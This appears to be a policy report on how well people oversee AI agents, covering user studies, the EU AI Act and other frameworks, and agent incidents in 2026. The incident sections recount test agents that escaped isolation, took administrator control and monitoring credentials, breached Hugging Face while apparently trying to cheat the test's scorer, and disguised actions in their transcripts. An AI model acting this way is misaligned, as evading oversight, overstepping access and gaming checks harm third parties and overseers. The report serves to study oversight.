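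Better displays can also mislead people. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. One suspected cause was that the display showed green ticks beside requirements that had not been met.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a related failure among 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was similar across tasks, but their success at finding defects varied widely. A company that judges reviewers by how much checking they do or how confident they are would therefore learn little about what they catch.

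Misleading evidence may come from the agent itself. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception that reached them through an agent. Reviewers should therefore see a record that the agent can't write. The design by Hossain and colleagues takes its facts from separate monitoring software rather than the agent's own account. In a separate test, however, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the reviewer never sees the ones it misses.

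None of these experiments varied how long people had to decide, so they can't show how quickly the catch rate falls as people have less time. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Swaroop and colleagues on decisions under time pressure, but it is about people taking an AI's advice rather than reviewing an agent's actions. The closest evidence for agents is the decision times in the table. People who had more to read took longer and let fewer harmful requests through, but the extra information, not the extra time, may account for all of the improvement.

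### Skilled people who don't look

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was 61%, and the difference from other developers was too small to distinguish from chance. The finished code may not show that the agent deleted a file or exposed a password.

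Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but they give companies little reason to expect an awareness course to fix the problem.

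Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them catch harmful actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. That figure isn't quite a catch rate, because some participants may have wanted the insurance. Thirty of 34 let the assistant phone the airport unasked, but only seven let it announce their trip publicly.

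Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence, choosing whether the assistant should be allowed to cause them, be forbidden to, or have to ask. They mostly chose "ask". They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreach they were shown, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. If the number of prompts were the whole problem, they should have approved less of it. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which actions they were asked about, and Yan assigned part of this group non-randomly. All the groups reported feeling firmly in control, including the one that blocked the least.

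### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

The experiments so far treat a reviewer's skill as fixed, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually destroys it. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on people who supervise automated systems. The more such a system can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about its current state, so she is poorly prepared when she has to step in.

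At the bank, a controller who used to prepare payments by hand might know that a certain supplier never bills in round sums. Once the agent prepares the payments, she has fewer chances to learn such things, and her successor may never learn them. She also gets used to approving, since the agent is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may then use her approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired reviewers approve any plan that is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour agents that write such plans, which would make the next reviewer's job even harder.

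Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite experienced developers who took passing tests as proof that code was correct, and users who describe supervising coding agents as stultifying. The argument is plausible, but much of this evidence concerns people using AI to do their work rather than reviewing an agent's actions, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how often reviewers catch harmful actions. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and compare them with colleagues who still did the work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues also call for more research on how the effect develops in practice.

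It also matters whether reviewers are only tired or have lost their skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which a night's sleep might well fix. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites, only as background, a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on. Neither result shows a lasting loss of skill.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article that makes much the same case, also confuses automation bias with the decay of skill. It reports error rates of about 55% in flight simulators, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. These were professional pilots, so the figure illustrates automation bias, not the decay of skill.

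The article also claims that capability and oversight risk rise together. If the argument holds, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, but the damage doesn't necessarily increase. If a bank's agent makes ten harmful payments in every 1,000 and the controller catches half, five get through. If a better agent makes only two and her catch rate falls to 20%, 1.6 get through. The bank is safer even though the controller catches a smaller share. However, the remaining errors may be the unusual and expensive ones, which require the experience she has lost.

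### Remedies, and how far anyone has tested them

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design for the reviewer's attention. Some of their remedies deliberately add friction. The controller might write down the amount she expects before she sees the agent's draft, so that the draft can't anchor her judgement. The software might also prompt her to name the assumption behind her approval, or make her choose between alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting one proposal.

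Friction takes up reviewers' time. If it added one minute to each two-minute review, the bank's 100 requests an hour would take 300 minutes to review, and the bank would need six reviewers instead of four. Friction therefore makes sense only for requests where a mistake would be serious.

Another remedy is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all the changes together, which would help her understand again what the agent is doing. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. This offers some support for the method, but it may only mean that careful people do both. Reviewing finished work also suits file edits much better than payments, since the bank may be unable to undo a completed batch.

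Employers would also have to change the job itself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between work with and without AI. They also recommend that staff regularly do the underlying task by hand, much as pilots practice flying without autopilot, and that no one review output that benefits them. Employers would have to stop paying bonuses for clearing the queue quickly.

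The paper also suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which is essentially what Anthropic did to its testers. This takes a long time to give precise results. If the bank planted one bad invoice a week for each reviewer, and a reviewer caught half of them over 50 weeks, the estimate of that reviewer's catch rate would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The paper warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could use it for other purposes, and that people may start aiming for a good score instead of careful review.

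Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that search engine users judge the page they get back, whereas agent users are asked to authorise a step in a plan that is already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. There is some sign of adaptation, however. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more.

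Better tools and clearer explanations can help reviewers, as the paper acknowledges and the experiment with the four displays suggests, but they are not enough. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust, and no display helps a reviewer who is exhausted or whose bonus depends on approving actions.

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet and that current rules require oversight now. They add that developers can't rely on training on human preferences to solve the problem if the people giving the feedback have stopped paying attention. This is their strongest point because it applies however capable the systems become.

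Their paper proposes remedies but tests none of them. The display that Hossain and colleagues built is the closest thing here to a tested remedy for agent approvals, but its advantage over an ordinary log is uncertain. The evidence for adding friction comes from studies of people taking AI advice. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case for themselves before they decide partly counters anchoring, but also makes them like the system less. None of the experiments described here tested breaks, rotation or practice without the agent. A company could test breaks by giving half its reviewers a pause after every thirty requests and comparing how many planted errors each half caught.

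## What laws and public frameworks say about human oversight

A bank that lets AI agents pay suppliers, screen job applicants or dismiss staff can consult several laws and public frameworks on human oversight. These can be compared by whether a reviewer must act before, during or after the AI's action, how quickly she must respond, what happens if she doesn't, whether anyone has to measure how well she catches errors, and whether the rule is binding.

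The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk. The list covers software that screens job applicants but probably not an agent that pays suppliers, so a bank could connect such an agent to the payment network without having to meet the Act's oversight rules.

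### What an overseer must be able to do

The Act's main rule on oversight applies to the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. In the current text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

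- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The five items cover much of what a reviewer needs, including evidence and the power to intervene. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item, because people in the studies Green reviewed kept deferring to machines even after training and explicit warnings. None of the items specifies how much time the reviewer should have.

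A court might still find a time requirement in the word "effectively", because a stop button is useless if nobody can reach it before the money leaves. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, supports that reading by calling for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". But a recital only helps to interpret the law, so a provider still has to guess how quickly the overseer must be able to intervene.

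Gardhouse and colleagues argue, more basically, that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. The designer of an automatic kill switch must specify in advance what should trigger it, which is hard if an agent keeps meeting new situations. A rollback requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after a final payment. These problems are serious for agents that act quickly and irreversibly, but much smaller for software that ranks job applicants, because the employer usually has days to review the ranking before notifying anyone.

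For most high-risk systems, the provider and the deployer can choose whether people intervene before, during or after the system acts. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is an approval gate, so nobody may act on the match if the reviewers don't respond.

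The two-person rule is a sensible response to mistakes like those of the London police officers who believed far too many facial recognition matches. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 9% would get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would probably be between 9% and 30%. The rule also does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are some of the settings where a wrong match can do the most damage.

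### Who has to make the oversight work

A well-designed stop button helps only if the person responsible for it is trained to use it. The European Commission's page on *Article 26* sets out the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". That phrase covers how quickly the deployer must report a dangerous system, but not how quickly it must stop an individual action.

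If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank fulfils the monitoring duty by following those rules. So whether its monitoring is fast enough depends largely on banking law.

Article 26 sets one exact deadline, which applies to police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect. They must request authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority beforehand or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. The deadline covers only permission to use the system and doesn't set how long an officer has to check a match.

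Lawyers and regulators disagree about how much a deployer has to do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design oversight measures and describe them to deployers, but that deployers don't have to implement them. On their reading, the duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. But the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, states that the deployer must implement the measures.

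The Spanish reading seems better where the measures are part of the instructions. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", and that wording would be odd if implementing them were optional. But AESIA's guide isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, a bank could appoint one reviewer even if the provider recommended four.

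### How a regulator might apply the rule

The Spanish guide gives some idea of what a regulator might expect. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action in advance, even when there are many, but it admits that the volume often makes this impossible. It advises against letting the system act first and having a person review the action afterwards, since harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. AESIA calls this arrangement "on the loop", although reviewing actions afterwards is closer to auditing. Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, it must be possible to switch the system off immediately.

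One of AESIA's examples is an insulin pump. The system proposes the next dose, and a doctor must confirm or adjust it before the patient refills the pump. AESIA sets no response time for the doctor. In its other example, a system that proposes welfare payments, AESIA notes that the decision does not have to be immediate. An insulin dose, however, may be urgent. If the doctor is asleep, the approval requirement holds back a necessary dose as well as a dangerous one, and AESIA doesn't explain what the patient should do while waiting.

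More usefully, the guide proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people notice. A doctor, for example, might have to spot an unsuitable dose, mark it as wrong and enter the correct one. The provider would build this mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and in training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. A safeguard like the one in Anthropic's experiment, where the planted commands could not run, might allow tests during ordinary work. Those tests would give a better estimate of how often people catch errors, because people in a training session expect mistakes.

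### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*.

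The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that this made compliance more burdensome than expected. Standards matter because Article 14 describes a goal and leaves the method open. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write one on human oversight. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially referenced, regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

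The oversight standard is still a draft. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for comments until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is not specific to any sector and is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market. Because it has to cover products as different as insulin pumps and recruitment software, it is unlikely to set a single reaction time. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly note that the accuracy standard offers metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. If the oversight standard takes the same approach, providers will know how to document their oversight but not how good it has to be.

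The European Commission has also promised guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Its non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address the earlier question of which systems are high-risk.

### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

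Suppose the bank uses AI to decide which employees to dismiss. If a manager genuinely makes each decision, it isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If the software decides under one of the exceptions, a human might not review the decision until the employee objects. Article 12 then gives the bank one month to tell her what it has done about her request, or up to three months if the case is complex. That deadline applies to the appeal, and Article 22 does not suspend the dismissal in the meantime.

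The word "solely" also gives employers a reason to add a manager who merely signs. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities say that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A manager with both could still approve 200 dismissals in four hours, an average of 72 seconds each. California's 2026 law against dismissals decided by AI alone raises the same question of how much a manager must do for a decision to count as her own.

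### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore wrote its guidance specifically for agents, and it covers the reviewer's work in much more detail. The government launched it in January 2026 as a set of recommendations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator, has since expanded it, partly in response to feedback from more than 60 companies. The June 2026 version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, so companies have to choose where a person's approval is necessary.

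IMDA recommends checkpoints before four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in medicine or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount

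If the bank took the second item literally, it would again need more than 33 reviewers for its fifty agents. But elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The bank could therefore follow the framework with many reviewers or few, depending on where it set the threshold.

A case study from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, shows how much a checkpoint depends on its settings. Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. The reviewer's first approval then effectively sets an upstream limit, and later uses of the command run without her review. Tencent tries to reduce this risk by requiring new approval when a previously approved type of command looks suspicious.

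IMDA also advises that requests to reviewers be short and clear, include useful information such as the level of risk, and leave out long logs and raw data. This is good advice for tired reviewers, but volunteers in a study by Hossain and colleagues did better with more evidence, so a short request should still give reviewers access to the details.

For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject. Because both decisions need one, approving isn't the easier choice.

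The framework also recommends regular audits of the reviewers. Companies can track the share of actions that reviewers reject or modify (the *override rate*) and how long reviewers take to respond. IMDA warns that a low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and that very short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. It added these measures in the updated version.

Both measures are easy to collect, since a system that logs approvals already has the data, but neither measures how many harmful actions a reviewer catches. An override rate has the same weakness as Anthropic's 97% approval rate, and a slow answer may mean that the reviewer was reading carefully or was away from the desk. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. If nine controllers approve 99% of payments and the tenth approves 90%, this method would flag the tenth,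 who may be the only one reading the invoices. A company can use these figures to decide where to look, but it still needs planted errors or a careful second review to find out whether the oversight works.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default if human supervisors can't be reached, or if an agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. Under its monitoring advice, low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority alert might halt the agent until a person can assess it. The chapter on oversight doesn't set a maximum time for people to respond, and the timing problem it raises is that they may answer too quickly.

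Companies don't have to follow any of this. The same is true of Singapore's separate paper on runtime safeguards in finance.

### General frameworks for managing AI risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its widely used, voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework treats human oversight as one part of a company's risk management. In it, NIST recommends that organisations define who oversees an AI system, document and assess that oversight, and have a way to override or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST also recommends safety metrics that reflect response times to system failures, but doesn't specify how short those times should be. An organisation that measures a response time of six hours has therefore followed the recommendation, even if that is too slow to be useful. In February 2026 NIST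 launched a separate initiative on standards for AI agents, focused on security and on how agents work together.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how to run a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Companies adopt it voluntarily, although a customer can require it in a contract. Outside auditors can certify companies that meet the standard. Certification is useful evidence that someone is responsible for the bank's agents and reviews how the bank manages them, but it doesn't show that the person at the approval gate can recognise a fraudulent invoice.

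### A rule written for attacks that leave no time

The US Defense Department has had to deal with speed more directly, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

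The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some weapons that operate under human supervision, including those that defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In such attacks, the crew faces the same latency and volume problems as the bank's reviewers, so the directive lets the weapon act while an operator supervises and can step in.

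The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including when the weapon malfunctions. This is in effect a review window, but the directive doesn't specify its length in seconds, so the standard could apply to a weapon of any speed. "Unacceptable" is vague, but the designer must at least compare how fast the operator can react with how fast damage builds up.

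The directive also covers some cases where no operator responds. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A less autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets an operator has selected, must not choose new ones if it loses contact with the operator.

These rules come from a military organisation with trained crews and a chain of command, and the department can change them itself. They also allow a risk that would be hard to justify elsewhere. Letting a ship's weapon fire by default makes sense because the ship may sink while waiting for approval, whereas the bank would only pay a supplier late.

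### The answers side by side

The table covers the texts that address the reviewer's work most directly.

| Text | When a person acts | Time limit | If nobody answers | Is the reviewer's effectiveness measured? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer choose; before acting on a remote biometric match, with exceptions | None for intervening in an action | No general rule; no action on an unconfirmed biometric match | These articles don't require it | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
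| Spanish guide to Article 14 | Usually before | None for the reviewer; someone must be able to switch the system off immediately | The action waits | Suggests planted errors before launch and in training | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before, or afterwards on request | One month to respond to a request, with a possible extension of two | The automated decision stands | Article 22 doesn't require it | Yes |
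| Singapore's framework for agents | Before, at checkpoints | None in the chapter on oversight | Deny the action | Recommends regular audits, including override rates and response times | No |
| NIST's risk framework | The organisation chooses | None, but safety metrics should reflect response times to failures | The organisation chooses, but the system should fail safely | Asks organisations to assess their oversight processes | No |
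| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | During, for supervised weapons | No figure; before unacceptable damage | A supervised weapon may continue within set limits | Requires weapons tests and periodic reviews of training | Within the department |

The two binding civilian laws are the least specific about how well a reviewer must perform. Singapore and Spain offer ways to check a reviewer's performance, but using them is voluntary.

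### Whether a law should set a response time

There are good reasons to leave fixed time limits out of a general law. A welfare office can take a week over a decision, but a hospital may have only minutes, so a single limit would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires oversight to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It is also largely *technology-neutral*, meaning that it describes what people must be able to do without assuming a particular kind of AI. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before agents built on language models were in wide use, so a rule written around the products of that year would probably not have covered them.

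A legal time limit could also make oversight worse. If the law gave the bank five minutes to answer each request, the easiest way to comply on a busy morning would be to read less. The regulator would see prompt answers while more bad payments got through. Singapore's auditors would be looking for this same problem when they check for suspiciously short response times.

Critics say a duty that doesn't specify timing is easy to meet on paper. The bank could appoint a trained overseer, give her a stop button, keep the logs and write a policy about automation bias. Its documents would be in order even if payments became final in one second and she needed five minutes to stop one. Regulators do not approve AI systems before they go on the market, and in most cases providers assess their own compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that this flexibility may help rules adapt, but warn that it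 also leads to conflicting interpretations and makes enforcement harder.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper on British policing, Relins and Birks (2026) object to treating different kinds of AI alike. They argue that human oversight made more sense for narrow systems, which produce a limited result such as a risk score or a face match. An officer can compare two photographs, but there is often no agreed test of whether a long analysis by a general-purpose model is right. They want governance documents to distinguish between narrow and general-purpose systems, and police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. Their preprint is mainly an argument about tools that analyse and write, but the problem may be worse for agents, whose plans can be just as hard to judge and may already be under way.

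Financial regulators already set precise triggers for halting trading, where they are dealing with one kind of market. A general law could instead require each deployer to work out its own review window for every type of consequential action, and to show in a test that its reviewers can notice, judge and stop a bad action within that window. This would set a timing requirement without imposing the same limit on everyone. It would suit both hospitals and welfare offices, and would still work if the technology changed. An inspector could check compliance by planting a harmless error and timing how long reviewers take to stop it.

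Such a rule would cost money, and the test would have to count wrong approvals as well as slow ones, or reviewers would just click faster. If a payment becomes final in one second, the controller can't pass the test, however well trained she is. The bank would have to hold the payment until she approves it, rely on an automated check, or stop letting the agent make such payments.

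## AI companies' own oversight rules and the incidents of 2026

The companies that develop the most capable AI agents also run them internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. Anthropic published a safety framework for its own models in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2026, agents from several AI companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The incidents give some idea of how long the companies took to notice what their agents were doing and to stop it.

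### What the frameworks govern

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It uses *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability that require stronger protection. Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A third applies when AI systems have enough access and independence to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. The fourth applies when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automated research has dramatically sped up AI progress.

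Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses its models, describes its protections and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other companies already create, the board and an independent trust must approve it too.

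OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar structure. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and at the "Critical" threshold it must also have safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Before a release, the group also reviews a separate report on how well the safeguards work, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

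At the bank, the equivalent would be a committee that decides whether the payment agent is safe enough to use and reviews that decision twice a year. The bank should have one, but the committee wouldn't see the payments.

### Who reviews an agent while it runs

Anthropic's policy comes closest to addressing this question in its threshold for sabotage, which mainly concerns AI systems used inside AI companies. The policy recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems won't commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects such an argument to draw on code review, limits on what the systems can access, and monitoring or restriction of their behaviour. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by other AI systems.

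Apart from code review, which may involve a person checking an agent's work before it takes effect, the policy doesn't require a person to approve an agent's actions while it runs. It also doesn't say how quickly anyone should respond to an alarm. Its shortest deadline is one week, for sending a Risk Report to outside reviewers after the board receives it. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

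Those deadlines suit model assessments, which take time to do well. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its tests three days after a three-month deadline and used the extra time to improve them. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A longer deadline can improve a capability test, but it would not fix a slow response to an intrusion.

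OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, escapes human control inside the company. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, safeguards at the High level must "sufficiently minimize" that risk. The commentary calls this standard "super vague", which seems fair, since two people could accept the standard and still disagree about whether someone should watch a test overnight. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet legal requirements, covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.

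The companies may still have working controls. Anthropic calls its policy only one part of its approach to safety, and a company might reasonably keep its emergency procedures in a different document. OpenAI was already monitoring some of its internal coding agents before the events of July. Finding out how well people could intervene requires looking at what happened when agents misbehaved.

### Two weeks of warning before the Hugging Face intrusion

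In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

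The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, according to The Record.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before that. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to one of the hacking tests. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents kept using an internal service so heavily that it failed on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control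 of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, so there was enough time for review. People noticed the activity, investigated it and could apparently have stopped it, but they judged it wrongly. This may have been partly because suspicious behaviour is normal in a test of hacking ability. A responder who sees an agent probing a network has to work out whether it is the wrong network. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response also didn't realise on 5 and 6 July that the agents' messages to one another mattered.

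Because the responders were on the loop, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it, which made the consequences of that misjudgement worse. If the test had needed fresh approval after a security alert, someone would have had to justify continuing it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which is how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have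 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert and nearly three hours after the agents read the secrets.

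This time the responders reached the right decision, but too late to protect the secrets. Stopping everything took even longer, since staff can't shut a model down quickly if they first have to find out where it is running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the attack. It then found another version from the same family still running, and shut that down on 29 July.

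### What outsiders could check

Even a careful audit with no deadline of seconds or minutes can involve more material than people can read. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many times more than they could read. At ten seconds each, the messages and files alone would have taken one person more than 190 hours. METR therefore had AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, do much of the analysis, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI.

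Reviewers also couldn't fully trust the transcripts. In about 7% of those METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, although only on a small scale. A reviewer would have seen commands that the agents hadn't actually run.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates as 26 June to 13 July, but METR read almost nothing from before 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start of the assignment. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The only explanation of why people let the test continue on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI, although independent researchers have confirmed much of what the agents did.

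METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. The interviews matter most for human oversight, because the agents' transcripts can't show why the person on call thought it was safe to continue.

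### The other incidents

OpenAI was one of several companies affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 systems. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May.

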